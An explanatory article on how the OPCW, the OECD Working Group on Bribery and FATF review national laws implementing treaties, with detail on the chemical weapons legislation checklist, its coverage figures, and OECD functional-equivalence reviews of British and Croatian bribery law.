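# How international bodies review the national laws that carry out treaties

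## Treaty duties, national law and the bodies that compare them

A treaty is an agreement between states and directly binds only states. Many treaties aim to control what people and firms do, such as making poisons or bribing foreign officials, so each member state has to pass its own law to reach them. The laws and binding regulations that a state adopts for this purpose are its implementing legislation. Lawyers call the process of turning the international duty into national law transposition. States do this separately, in their own legal vocabulary and at their own pace, so the results differ, and several international bodies exist partly to compare them. Three have done so long enough to produce a large record: the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Working Group on Bribery of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the Financial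 Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering.

### From a duty on states to a rule for people

Under Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, each member state undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. This undertaking binds only states, so to imprison a chemist for making a nerve agent, a prosecutor needs a national law that makes the act a crime and sets a penalty, and a court with the power to try it. The Convention does not supply these itself, but Article VII requires each member state to do so. The state must prohibit people and firms on its territory from doing what the Convention forbids states to do, back the prohibition with penal law, and extend that law to its own nationals when they act abroad.

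Drafters can do much of this by changing the subject of a sentence. The model law that officials drafted in 1996, which the Director-General reproduced in the OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), begins "No person shall" and then copies Article I almost word for word. The officials added two verbs, "own" and "possess", so that the law would work against terrorists as well as governments.

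Other duties are harder to write into national law. The Convention limits a whole country to one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals, and no single firm can comply with a national total. Australia therefore required a permit for each facility that handles these chemicals and forbade the government to grant permits that could together exceed one tonne, as Faiza Patel King describes in a chapter of *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, the collection edited by Thakur and Haru (2006). A laboratory may hold up to 100 grams without a permit for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, provided it produces none. Implementing legislation thus does more than define crimes. *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from VERTIC, a non-profit group that helps governments draft such laws, also includes licensing, the collection of data from industry and the legal means to host international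 inspectors.

A gap in one country's law is also a problem for other countries, which gives states one practical reason to take an interest in each other's laws. States often extradite a suspect or hand over evidence only if the act is a crime in both countries. The OPCW Director-General warned in 1998 that a missing offence could block legal assistance, because of the principles that there is no crime and no punishment without a law. The Director-General added that very different penalties could have the same effect.

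### Treaties with direct effect

In some countries a treaty becomes part of national law once the state has ratified it, and people can rely on it in court. Lawyers say that such a treaty has direct effect or, in American usage, is self-executing. Senegal's experience suggests that these countries still need implementing legislation.

Senegal ratified the United Nations Convention against Torture in 1986. Article 79 of its constitution makes treaties directly applicable, and its parliament had made torture a crime under the criminal code. In January 2000 a group of Chadians filed a complaint in Dakar against Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, who had taken refuge in Senegal, and a magistrate charged him as an accomplice to torture. Senegal's highest criminal court ended the case in March 2001, leaving no court in the country that could hear it. The court held, according to the complainants'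 quotation of the ruling in the UN Committee against Torture's *Communication No. 181/2001* (2006), that article 79 could not apply where the treaty required prior legislation, and that parliament had never amended the article that lists when Senegalese courts may try foreigners for acts committed abroad.

In *Medellín v. Texas*, according to the summary that FindLaw reproduces, the US Supreme Court held that a treaty is not binding domestic law unless Congress has passed a statute to implement it or the treaty itself conveys an intention to be self-executing. On the usual view, even a self-executing treaty cannot create a federal crime. Dodge (2013), in *Self-Executing Treaties, Criminal Law, and Bond v. United States*, traced that rule to Supreme Court decisions of 1812 and 1816 and concluded that the Chemical Weapons Convention could never have created a federal offence by itself. Marty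 Lederman disputed this in a comment under Dodge's post, objecting that neither those decisions nor any other Supreme Court decision establishes the rule.

The need for a statute is not universal either. Dodge reports that some countries give treaties direct effect even in criminal law and have done so with this Convention, although the OPCW's Director-General wrote in 1998 that it "is not self-executing". Still, a statute is usually needed because of how treaties are worded. A clause that requires each state to enact penal legislation is an instruction to a legislature. It does not fix a prison term or name a court, so a judge who tried to apply it to a defendant would have to invent both.

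### Four questions about a national law

A reviewer comparing a treaty with a country's laws can most easily check whether an implementing law exists at all, because that takes no legal expertise.

The next thing to check is coverage, meaning whether national law contains a provision for each required measure, regardless of the provision's quality. Checking this requires a checklist and someone able to read statutes. King notes that the OPCW has taken this approach by asking member states whether their laws include certain provisions.

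Judging whether each provision achieves what the duty requires is harder, and the result can differ from the checklist's in either direction. King's comparison of Australia and France, in Thakur and Haru's collection, includes an apparent gap that another law fills. The Australian chemical weapons act expressly applies to Australian citizens abroad. The French act has no such clause, and a checker who read only that act would mark it as missing. But the French penal code already applies to any serious crime that a French national commits outside France, so in principle France meets the duty.

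The opposite error, approving a law that covers too little, is worse. The Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts unless someone intends it for a permitted use, in types and quantities that fit that use. Its lists of chemicals mainly determine how closely inspectors monitor them. A national law that banned only the listed chemicals would pass a crude checklist, because it would contain a prohibition and a penalty, but it would leave unlisted poisons legal. *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Sims, 2003) makes this point about the people a law covers as well as the chemicals. In Britain, campaigners pressed for a clause binding officials, soldiers and ministers, so that government service could never be an excuse, and parliament put it into the Chemical Weapons Act of 1996. Sims concludes that laws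 that are not comprehensive "fall short in quality", however many states have passed them.

The last of the four questions is whether anybody uses the law. Senegal removed the obstacles to a trial by amending its code in 2007 and its constitution in 2008. A new complaint against Habré reached Dakar in 2008, but the authorities opened no inquiry into the facts. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, held that adopting all the necessary legislation was not sufficient. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 20 July 2012* (2012), the state also had to exercise the jurisdiction it had given itself, starting by establishing the facts. This question takes the most resources to answer because the evidence is in case files, budgets and what investigators tell visitors, rather than in the statutes.

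The next sections cover these questions in order, with a section on how reviewers weigh gaps added before the one on use. The remaining sections cover who makes the judgement, what comes of it, and finally how a regime for advanced AI could grade national laws.

### The three regimes

The OPCW, based in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had 193 member states in July 2025. Its permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, track national laws by correspondence. Each year they send every member a diplomatic note with tables to fill in, compare the answers with earlier ones, and ask about discrepancies. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) describes the system as "based on self-reporting". If a state does not answer, its earlier status generally stands. The Secretariat sorts members by whether their legislation covers all, some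 or none of the seven groups of legal measures it expects of every member, and publishes each state's result in an annual report to the organisation's governing bodies. On request, it also reads a country's draft or existing law and advises whether it meets the Convention.

The OECD Working Group on Bribery, created in 1994, oversees the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention and a 2021 recommendation that supplements it. The convention requires each party to make it a crime to bribe a foreign public official in international business. The OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* lists 46 parties: all 38 OECD members and eight other countries, among them Brazil, South Africa and Russia, whose participation the OECD has suspended since April 2022 except for monitoring. The other parties evaluate each country in successive phases over many years, and the fourth phase is now under way. Their reports draw on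 a visit to the country and on the views of companies, academics and civil society groups. The Working Group adopts each report by "consensus minus one", so the country under evaluation cannot veto the findings, and then publishes it with recommendations for that country.

Unlike the other two, FATF has no founding treaty; the G7 governments set it up in 1989. Its 40 Recommendations are standards that governments do not sign or ratify, and ignoring them does not in itself break international law. FATF has only about forty members, but regional bodies built on the same pattern apply the Recommendations to most of the rest of the world, and the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use the same assessment method. In a mutual evaluation, FATF's name for its peer review, experts from several members assess another country and FATF publishes a report with ratings. FATF's *The 2022 and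 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* explains that the assessors look separately at technical compliance, meaning whether the laws, rules and institutional powers that the Recommendations call for are in place, and at effectiveness, which they judge against 11 intended results. The current round began in 2024 and is due to take six years, compared with an average of ten for earlier rounds. A country that does badly can end up on a public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. Although there is no treaty duty to transpose, the assessors ask much the same questions about national law as treaty reviewers do, and in practice governments rewrite their statutes to satisfy them.

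Only two of these systems, the Working Group and FATF, are peer review. *Peer Review*, Pagani's paper for the OECD, defines the practice as the systematic examination and assessment of a state's performance by other states, with the ultimate aim of helping it improve its policies and keep to established standards. At the OPCW, a state describes its own law and international civil servants check the description, which is better called secretariat monitoring. In a footnote to his 1998 note, the OPCW Director-General mentioned that members of the World Trade Organization had just spent two years examining each other's intellectual property laws through a "peer group" of national experts. The OPCW has not adopted this model. The closest equivalent in its 2025 report is a forum where member states assess their own frameworks and look for gaps.

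### Inspections and court rulings

The OPCW both reviews national laws and inspects sites. Its inspectors routinely visit chemical plants, and a member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. Inspectors can check whether a plant matches its owner's declaration, but they can't learn from a visit whether the national law covers citizens abroad.

National law affects international inspections because it decides how inspectors get into a factory. In Australia an OPCW team needs the occupier's consent or a magistrate's warrant. France requires only notice to the owner for a routine visit, but it requires a judge's permission for a challenge inspection of private premises. King pointed out in Thakur and Haru's volume that a court in either country might examine the merits of an inspection and refuse it, which would put the government in breach of the Convention because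 of its own law. She advised states to keep the standard for a warrant as low as possible.

A defective law is different from a breach of the treaty. The American implementing act of 1998 allows the president to refuse an inspection, which the Convention does not permit. Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law writing in the same volume, argued that the United States did not break the Convention by passing this clause, because its obligation is to admit inspectors, and that it would do so only if it turned them away. A reviewer of national laws need not wait for a refusal and can flag the clause while it is still easy to amend.

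Courts review national laws later than peer reviews do, and on narrower terms. Belgium, which wanted Habré tried or extradited, brought a case against Senegal at the ICJ in February 2009, claiming among other things that Senegal had legislated too late. The judges declined to rule on that claim because Senegal had amended its law before the case began and Belgium accepted that it had, so no dispute on the point remained. They did find that Senegal had breached its duty to make an immediate inquiry into the facts, and they counted the missing legislation as one cause of the delay in bringing Habré's case to the prosecuting authorities. Unlike a peer review, such a judgment binds the parties, but this one did not address any other member's law. Before the court could take the case, there had to be a state willing to sue another, an existing dispute between them, failed negotiations, and a request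 for arbitration followed by at least six months without agreement on how to arrange it.

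## Is every required measure in the law? The chemical weapons checklist

Every year the OPCW counts how many of its members have the required measures in national law, and publishes enough detail for an outsider to check the count. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to pass penal laws that bind people and firms at home and nationals abroad, give other members legal assistance, set up a National Authority (the office that deals with the OPCW and other governments), and inform the OPCW of the laws and administrative measures it has adopted. The checklist now in use dates from 2013, sixteen years after the Convention entered into force.

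### The initial and additional measures

The checklist begins with seven "initial measures". Member states regard them as the minimum even for a country that has no chemical weapons and no chemical plant it must declare to the OPCW. Such a country needs:

- definitions of the Convention's main terms
- controls on toxic chemicals, including a duty on traders to report imports and exports of the chemicals on the Convention's three lists, called schedules
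- a prohibition of the activities that the Convention forbids
- penalties for breaking the law
- penal law that applies to its nationals abroad
- a legal basis for ministries to issue detailed regulations
- a National Authority.

A country with declarable plants also needs "additional measures". Its law must require a licence to produce chemicals on Schedule 1, the strictest of the lists, and must make plant owners supply the data for the country's declarations to the OPCW. It must also give inspectors access and the help of plant staff, and protect confidential information.

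The OPCW's total for the additional measures is hard to use. In the *Overview of the Status of the Implementation of Article VII* (2021), the Secretariat reported that 103 states had adopted all of them, whereas its 2025 total of 126 covers states that had adopted "one or more". The 126 also include countries that have reported no declarable plants, while some countries with such plants have reported no measures. Neither figure shows what share of the countries with a chemical industry have adequate laws for it. One component of the total is rules on industry's initial declarations. For 2013, the Secretariat credited 177 states with full rules of this kind, although only 142 had reported any implementing legislation, so the 177 figure was probably recording something other than laws.

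### From a diplomatic note to one of three categories

The Secretariat sent its yearly diplomatic note, or note verbale, on 17 March 2025, with one table (or "matrix") for the initial measures and another for the additional ones. It stopped counting submissions on 31 July and issued its report on 26 August, in time for the October meeting of the OPCW's Executive Council. Since 2020 officials have been able to fill in the tables online, where they can see their country's answers from earlier years. About 40 per cent of the 2025 submissions were made online.

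The matrix divides the seven initial measures into 14 columns. The OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) explains that an X marks a measure that is fully in place, an X in brackets marks a partial one, and a blank means there is none. A definition gets an X only if it "fully reflects" the Convention's meaning, and a reporting rule gets one only if the law also punishes people who ignore it. The marking rules also allow for different legal techniques, so a country needs no explicit ban on an activity if its licensing system ensures that nobody can get permission for it.

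The Secretariat then weighs the new answers with older ones and its own earlier assessments, and puts the country into one of the three categories (all, some or none). A country in the "none" category may still have many laws that touch on chemicals. Suriname's first submission, in November 2017, included a shipping act from 1908, a firearms law from 1930 and a pesticides act from 1972, but in 2019 the Secretariat still listed Suriname among the countries that had not reported any implementing legislation.

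The marks in the columns don't fully determine the final category. In the 2020 matrix, Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq both had an X in every column except nationals abroad, which was blank, but the Secretariat counted Bosnia and Herzegovina as complete and Iraq as incomplete. Bosnia and Herzegovina may have relied on a general rule elsewhere in its penal code, as France does, but the matrix doesn't show whether it did. Cambodia also counted as complete, although it had only partial marks in five columns. "All initial measures" therefore seems to mean that the Secretariat was satisfied overall, which is a looser test than a full mark in every column.

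This system took a long time to develop. *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025) reports that when members agreed on an action plan in October 2003, about 60 per cent had told the OPCW about their laws and about a third said they had legislation covering all key areas. That month the members also asked every government to send the full text of its laws. In 2005 they called it imperative that the remaining countries act without delay, and in 2009 they invited the Secretariat to report annually. By 2013 they considered the Secretariat's criteria "obsolete and ineffective" and replaced them with the present ones, so figures from before 2013 are not directly comparable with later ones.

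### Coverage in 2013 and 2025

According to the OPCW, as of 31 July 2025, 130 of the 193 members had legislation covering all the initial measures, 36 had legislation covering some, and 27 either had no implementing law or had not reported one. The corresponding figures for 2013 were 107, 35 and 47. The number of members with legislation covering all the measures therefore grew by 23 in twelve years, or just under two a year.

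The real gain may be larger, because the 2013 figure looks too high. Only 94 countries had a full definition of "toxic chemical" that year, so at least 13 of the 107 "complete" countries lacked one. The 2025 totals don't have this inconsistency, since even the least common measure is fully in place in 132 countries. The table shows how many countries have each measure fully in place. It omits the National Authority, which every member except Somalia has designated.

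| Measure | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on chemical weapons | 135 | 153 |
| Penalty for breaking that ban | 133 | 150 |
| Definition of "chemical weapons" | 123 | 148 |
| Definition of "toxic chemical" | 94 | 143 |
| Legal basis for regulations | 95 | 142 |
| Definition of "precursor" (an ingredient of a toxic chemical) | 95 | 141 |
| Ban on forbidden dealings in listed chemicals | 105 | 140 |
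| Penalty for such dealings | 107 | 139 |
| Definition of permitted purposes | 96 | 139 |
| Reports on transfers, Schedule 1 | 103 | 136 |
| Reports on transfers, Schedule 3 | 98 | 134 |
| Reports on transfers, Schedule 2 | 98 | 133 |
| Penal law that reaches nationals abroad | 122 | 132 |

Of the required measures, countries most often adopt the ban and its penalty. At least 20 of the 63 countries with incomplete laws have full penalties for chemical weapons offences, so a prosecutor there might well be able to charge somebody who made a nerve agent at home. They tend to lack the administrative measures, above all the reporting of trade in listed chemicals, which would let a government notice a suspicious purchase before anyone had made a weapon.

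Extending penal law to citizens abroad has made the least progress. It was among the more common measures in 2013, but the number of countries with it has grown by only ten since, and it is now the least common. At least 21 countries fully ban chemical weapons at home but do not fully extend their penal law to their citizens abroad. Some of the slow growth reflects better information. The total fell from 131 in 2017 to 124 in 2020, while several governments were correcting their earlier answers.

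The 63 countries without complete legislation are unevenly spread. Africa has 27, out of 52 members in the region, and 16 of those 27 have reported no implementing law. Asia has 18 out of 56, and Latin America and the Caribbean 15 out of 33. The group of Western European and other states has only three (Andorra, Iceland and San Marino), and Eastern Europe has none. Many of the 63 are very small. In 2021, 23 of the 75 countries that lacked complete legislation were small island developing states, which have no large chemical industries and little trade in chemicals. The Secretariat still insists that the convention will not be fully implemented without them.

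### A penal code without the treaty's definitions

Suppose a country has no chemical weapons act, but one article of its penal code makes it a crime to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons and sets a prison term, without defining the term "chemical weapons". The ban and the penalty would each get a mark, and a general rule elsewhere in the code might get another for covering nationals abroad. The four columns for definitions would be blank, as would those for transfer reports and regulations. Dominica's row in the 2020 matrix was close to this, with marks only for a ban on chemical weapons, a penalty and a National Authority, and the Secretariat placed the country in the middle category.

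A law can be complete despite such blanks. The Secretariat has found that some countries cannot copy all the definitions into their laws because of their drafting style or because the law is an omnibus text, such as a penal code. Some countries have a catch-all clause under which terms defined in a treaty keep that meaning in national law, and the Secretariat looks for one first. If there is none, it asks the government how its legal system treats such terms, then makes what it calls a "reasonable determination". Laos passed two implementing laws in 2016 and 2017, but the Secretariat moved it into the complete group only in 2018, after consultations specifically about definitions.

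The question matters because the Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose. If judges read the undefined term in the penal code more narrowly, for example as covering only well-known military agents, a less familiar poison could fall outside the law. The lack of a definition doesn't show how judges would read the term, so the Secretariat is right to ask. But in asking, it goes beyond the checklist and assesses what the law does.

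This country's law would be incomplete even if its definitions were read generously. A judge can interpret a term in the light of a treaty, but cannot interpret a murder-style offence as requiring an importer to report a shipment of precursors, or as giving a ministry the power to demand a report. Iceland's law in 2020, for example, defined and banned chemical weapons, punished violations and applied to Icelanders abroad, but it had no provisions on reporting transfers of listed chemicals and no basis for regulations. The middle category was therefore correct on this point.

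A country can cover all the initial measures by amending its penal code if its other laws already cover the rest. Georgia brought its criminal code into line with the Convention in December 2018, and the Secretariat then recorded its legal framework as covering every initial measure.

### What governments report about themselves

More governments answer the yearly note now than when the present checklist was new. The Secretariat received 53 replies in both 2014 and 2015, a record 140 in 2024, and 136 in 2025. But the countries whose information is most needed reply less often. In 2025, only 9 of the 27 countries with no reported law answered, compared with about three-quarters of the others. In 2019, the Secretariat heard from only two of the 23 small island states whose laws were incomplete.

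The count can include answers that are years old. Kiribati and Niue last updated their entries in 2010, Comoros in 2011 and Lesotho in 2012. The Secretariat lists all four as covering every initial measure, although members agreed on those measures only in 2013. The Secretariat may have matched the older laws to the new criteria itself. Still, Comoros and Kiribati received only partial marks on some transfer reports in the 2020 matrix, and the Secretariat wrote in 2019 that some countries with laws from before 2013 might need a comprehensive review.

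The OPCW also does not hold every text. By July 2025, 166 countries had reported implementing legislation, but only 159 had sent copies of some or all of their measures, so the Secretariat has no text from the government for at least seven of the 166. The three categories also do not cover whether a law has been updated for the changes to Schedule 1 that took effect in 2020.

Officials who fill in the matrix often have trouble finding out what their own country's laws contain. Several National Authorities told the Secretariat that they had no full overview of the relevant laws and that other ministries did not inform them of new ones. Staff leave, and their successors can't find the earlier answers. By 2018 the Secretariat had concluded that, in a number of cases, self-assessment "has not proven to be the most effective means" of collecting the information. It called for an urgent qualitative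 review of members' laws, or at least clearer reporting guidelines, and began such a review with the countries concerned.

### Why the count fell from 122 to 118

The number of countries with complete laws rose from 107 in 2013 to 122 in 2017, stayed there in 2018, and then slipped. In its reports, the Secretariat named the countries that joined or left this group and explained why.

| Report | Complete | Moved out | Moved in |
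|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 122 | Iraq | Laos |
| 2019 | 119 | Andorra, Bolivia, Kyrgyzstan, Slovakia | Georgia |
| 2020 | 119 | The Gambia, Niger | Chile, Slovakia |
| 2021 | 118 | Mauritania | none |

Each country that moved out of the group did so because someone rechecked the earlier answer and decided it was wrong; none had repealed a law. Georgia and Chile entered the group between the 2018 and 2021 reports by passing legislation. Without the corrections, the count would have risen to 124.

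Governments usually raised the errors themselves, so the Secretariat's reading of legal texts explains less of the fall than one might expect. The OPCW reported in 2019 that new members of Andorra's National Authority had reviewed its earlier submissions and found that their predecessors had interpreted the law too broadly. Bolivia had claimed full coverage until 2017 and withdrew the claim in 2018. The Secretariat then read Bolivia's laws and confirmed the correction. The OPCW (2020) reported that The Gambia and Niger had been credited with complete laws although they had not adopted any implementing legislation.

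Three states found gaps in their laws while working with the Secretariat. Iraqi and Secretariat lawyers found gaps in Iraq's laws during a week-long workshop in The Hague in April 2018, and the OPCW cited the workshop as its reason for changing Iraq's status. Kyrgyzstan reviewed its laws with the Secretariat's help the same year. Mauritania's status changed after one of the OPCW's legislative review forums, where states assess their own laws. The Secretariat may also have contributed to the other corrections, since it was pressing governments at the time to explain changed answers.

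In an unusual case, Slovakia told the Secretariat in 2018 that a comprehensive review had found no provision extending its penal law to Slovaks abroad, and it lost its complete status. Slovakia later called its answer to this yes-or-no question an administrative error, and the Secretariat restored the status.

The countries that the Secretariat examined closely were mostly those that had asked for help or had sent in inconsistent answers, so these corrections do not give an error rate for the whole list. A country that repeats the same mistaken answer every year gives the Secretariat no reason to look. The online platform has made inconsistencies easier to spot, but it does not help find mistakes that are repeated consistently.

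The number of countries with complete legislation has recovered since 2021, to 128 according to the OPCW (2024) and to 130 a year later. The country lists for 2021 and 2025 show that twelve countries have joined the complete group and none has left it. The twelve include Iraq and Kyrgyzstan, each of which had lost its complete status in a review that also produced draft text to fill the gaps in its law. Andorra, Bolivia and Mauritania still have only partial legislation, and the Gambia and Niger still have no implementing law.

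The annual total can rise without a new statute. In 2025, the Secretariat moved the Philippines and Samoa into the complete group after considering their latest submissions and reviewing the information it held. The total is therefore safer to read as a record of what the Secretariat currently knows than as a count of laws passed that year.

### Why laws are late, and what the OPCW does about it

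Most of the countries without a law have started on one. Of the 27 with nothing reported in 2025, all but Eritrea and Papua New Guinea had told the Secretariat of a draft. Drafts tend to stall inside government, before they reach parliament. In 2021, 65 countries had a draft waiting for government approval and only five had one before the legislature.

The Secretariat gives several reasons for the slow adoption of these laws. Governments have more pressing business, and after an election the Secretariat must explain the Convention again to new ministers. Ministries disagree or fail to coordinate. A few countries lack lawyers with the technical knowledge to write the draft. Caribbean states chose to prepare a single law on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, which suits small administrations where the same office handles all of them. The Secretariat accepted this reasoning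 but found that the wider scope slowed adoption considerably.

The OPCW does not penalise a country for a missing law, so the Secretariat relies on help and persuasion. In the year to July 2025 it commented on legal texts from six countries, provision by provision, and held legislative review forums for Namibia and for São Tomé and Príncipe. It brought a delegation from the Marshall Islands, including three members of parliament, to The Hague to discuss their bill. At a conference for 23 African states, officials used role play to practise arguing for a law at home. The Secretariat also pairs National Authorities so that an experienced one can advise another. Cuba, for example, helped Bolivia write the first draft of a bill.

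This help can work fairly quickly. Georgian officials drafted their criminal code amendments with the Secretariat at a workshop in May 2017, and parliament passed them nineteen months later. The Secretariat has had to start over with some other countries that had a draft more than ten years earlier, because the officials who worked on it had left. In 2025 the Gambia, Niger and Somalia reported that they had dropped their existing drafts and would start new ones.

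## Does a differently worded law do the same work? The foreign bribery reviews

The OPCW's Secretariat sometimes has to ask how a country's judges would read an undefined term. Reviewers of foreign bribery laws ask that kind of question about almost every clause. The OECD Working Group on Bribery asks whether courts would convict the same people for the same acts under a national statute as under the treaty's wording. It calls this standard functional equivalence, and it does not expect the statute to repeat the treaty's words.

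### What functional equivalence means

The governments that negotiated the Anti-Bribery Convention in 1997 wanted similar results from very different legal systems, and wanted them quickly. In their official notes, the OECD's *Commentaries on the Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials* (1997), they sought functional equivalence among the measures countries take to punish foreign bribery, without requiring uniformity or changes to the fundamental principles of any country's legal system. According to Mark Pieth, a Swiss law professor who chaired the Working Group for many years, this method assumes that every legal system has its own logic.

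The Commentaries turn this into a test. A country may define the crime in its own way, provided that a prosecutor does not have to prove anything beyond what the treaty's definition would require. A law therefore passes if it requires the prosecutor to prove less than the treaty does, but fails if it adds even one requirement, however closely it otherwise follows the treaty.

According to the Commentaries, for example, a general law against bribing agents, meaning people who act for somebody else, could comply without mentioning foreign officials. A law against payments that induce an official to breach a duty could also comply if every official has a duty to act impartially and the definition of that duty is "autonomous", so that the prosecutor need not prove the law of the official's own country. Otherwise a court trying a case about a bribe to another country's minister would first have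 to establish the minister's duties under that country's law, perhaps with evidence from the minister's own government.

### The offence, element by element

Article 1 of the OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials* (1997) defines foreign bribery in one long sentence. Reviewers split it into nine or ten elements and look for each in the national law. The table applies this test to two laws. One is Britain's Prevention of Corruption Act 1906, which the Working Group examined in December 1999 for the OECD's *Review of Implementation of the Convention and 1997 Recommendation*. The other is article 294 of Croatia's Criminal Act, reviewed in the OECD's *Phase 1 Evaluation of Croatia* (2023).

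| Element in the treaty | Britain's 1906 Act | Croatia's article 294 |
|---|---|---|
| Any person | "Any person", including companies | "Whoever" |
| Intentionally | "Corruptly" | Direct or indirect intent |
| Offers, promises or gives | "Gives or agrees to give or offers" | The same three verbs |
| Any undue advantage, in money or otherwise | "Any gift or consideration" | Any undue benefit, whatever its value |
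| Directly or through an intermediary | Silent | Silent on the briber, but punishes the intermediary |
| To a foreign public official | "Any agent", with no mention of foreign officials | A long definition close to the treaty's |
| For that official or a third party | Silent | "That or another person" |
| So that the official acts, or refrains from acting, in relation to official duties | Any act in relation to the "principal's affairs or business" | Any act within or beyond the official's authority |
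| To obtain business or another improper advantage | No such requirement | No such requirement |

In the last row, neither law requires proof that the briber wanted business, so both are broader than the treaty on this point and comply with it. When a law doesn't mention something the treaty covers, the reviewer looks at other parts of the law. Croatia's offence does not say that a bribe may pass through a go-between, but the code punishes go-betweens and people who commit a crime together. The Working Group concluded that these rules seemed to cover the case and decided to check them later against real judgments.

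The term "foreign public official" takes the most work to check, because it includes people not usually thought of as officials. Under the OECD's commentaries, a manager of a state-controlled company counts unless the company operates on normal commercial terms, without subsidies or other privileges. Paying an official who has no power over the decision can also be bribery, for example when an executive pays a senior official to pressure a colleague who awards contracts.

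A reviewer also looks for defences that would narrow the crime. The treaty covers a bribe even if it was small, local custom tolerated it or the briber had the best bid anyway. It exempts payments that the written law of the official's country allows and small "facilitation" payments that get an official to do a routine job, such as issuing a permit. Croatia told the Working Group that its law also bans facilitation payments. The treaty permits such a ban but does not require it.

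### Companies, penalties, jurisdiction and time limits

The treaty allows more national variation in the rules around the offence. Every party must make companies liable for foreign bribery, but countries whose legal systems do not recognise crimes by companies may use civil or administrative penalties, provided these are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

Countries also differ on whose conduct makes the company liable. In its 2021 recommendation, the OECD prefers a flexible rule that can cover the conduct of staff at various levels. It accepts a rule limited to top managers as functionally equivalent if the company is liable when a top manager pays the bribe, orders or authorises it, or fails to prevent a subordinate from paying it. Croatia's law covers people "at any level" who carry out the company's business, as well as poor supervision by managers, so the reviewers were largely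 satisfied.

Reviewers compare the penalty for bribing foreign officials with the penalty for bribing the country's own officials, and check that the prison term is long enough to allow extradition. Britain could extradite only for crimes that carried at least twelve months in prison. Its judge-made bribery offence had no set prison term, so the reviewers asked whether it would qualify.

A country must be able to prosecute if any part of the bribery happened on its territory. British officials said that one telephone call into the country was enough. A country must prosecute its citizens for bribes paid abroad only as far as its general principles for prosecuting nationals extend, which is a weaker duty than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Britain kept the power to prosecute citizens for acts abroad to a few crimes, such as murder and sexual offences against children, so the Working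 Group only encouraged it to consider adding bribery.

The treaty requires an "adequate" limitation period, the time within which a prosecution must start. It does not set a number of years, so the reviewer has to judge what is adequate. Britain had no limit for corruption offences, so the question did not arise there.

### How a Phase 1 review works

The Working Group checks legal texts in Phase 1 and examines their use in practice mainly in later phases. Phase 1 starts with a questionnaire to the country (OECD, 2024). The answers must cover everything in the legal system that is relevant to the treaty, including court decisions, other treaties and the constitution. Reviewers need this material to apply the equivalence test, because the rule that fills an apparent gap may be in a different statute.

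The Working Group consults the country under review and picks two other members to lead the examination. Those two governments choose the experts. The OECD's secretariat sends the country's answers to all members, and the secretariat and lead examiners ask for any missing information. A provisional report goes to the whole Working Group. The country may open the discussion by presenting its approach, and then any delegate can ask questions. Finally, the members adopt a report with conclusions for publication.

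Reviewers do not visit the country at this stage, so they depend on the government's account of its own law, although delegates from dozens of other countries can challenge that account. Many of the reports' claims about how a law works begin with phrases such as "Croatia states that" or "the U.K. authorities explain that".

### Gaps that recur

The Working Group has questioned in both early and recent reviews whether national laws cover bribes to foreign members of parliament. In 1999 it doubted that either of Britain's offences covered such bribes. In December 2024 it found that Croatian law did not clearly prohibit bribing foreign legislators for anything other than their votes, according to the OECD's *Croatia has made progress in implementing the Anti-Bribery Convention* (2024).

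Company liability is another weak point. In 2008 the Working Group was still pressing Britain to reform it. In 2023 Croatia did not explain how its law would treat a parent company whose subsidiary, a separate legal person, had paid the bribe.

Some laws make a prosecution depend on another government. If Croatia refuses to extradite one of its citizens, it opens its own case only if the foreign state requests this and supplies the evidence. The OECD's report on Croatia notes that the Working Group had already advised against requiring such a request, citing its review of Costa Rica. A foreign state may be unwilling to make that request when its own officials took the bribe.

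*The "Fight Song" of International Anti-Bribery Norms and Enforcement* (Kuehl 2019) makes a wider comparison, using the Working Group's third-phase reports on 14 large economies, including Germany, the United States, Argentina and Turkey. It finds "drastic differences" in how they had carried out the Convention, and recommends longer and more uniform limitation periods, clearer statutes, protection for whistleblowers, and heavier penalties and confiscation. The sample leaves out the smaller parties, so it cannot show how common each gap is across the membership.

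### The United Kingdom, 1998 to 2010

Britain ratified the Convention in December 1998 without passing a new law, after a review completed that November concluded that existing law was sufficient. But in March 1998 the Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, had called the law on corruption unsatisfactory and recommended a modern statute.

At the first review, in December 1999, British officials relied on the 1906 Act and on the judge-made offence of bribing a person in public office. Their argument was respectable, because the 1906 Act was a law against bribing agents, which is the example the Commentaries give of a law that could comply. They also cited a 1989 case in which the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a man named Raud for conspiring with an agent of the Irish government to sell Irish passports. But the appeal was about a point of jurisdiction,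 so it gave only limited support on who counts as an agent.

The Working Group was not persuaded. The 1906 Act's list of agents expressly included people who served the Crown or a local council, but no foreign officials. Nobody seemed to have used the judge-made offence to prosecute a foreign bribe. Whether the law covered foreign bribery therefore depended on future court decisions, and a conviction might breach the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids punishing people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them. British officials conceded that the Act did not cover bribes to British judges or members of Parliament for their official acts, but suggested that it might cover bribes to foreign judges and legislators, because a court would look at their status under the foreign constitution. The reviewers thought this conflicted with the requirement of an autonomous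 definition.

The doubt also affected other duties, because British rules on money laundering, extradition, searches on behalf of foreign prosecutors and tax deductions all depended on foreign bribery being a crime under British law. The Working Group did not go so far as to find a breach. It wrote that it was "not in a position to determine" that British law complied, and urged the government to pass a specific statute as a priority.

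Hansard's *OECD Convention on Bribery* (2000) records a minister telling Parliament that the report would come out at an OECD meeting at the end of June 2000. The government promised a foreign bribery law that same month, according to Transparency International UK (2008).

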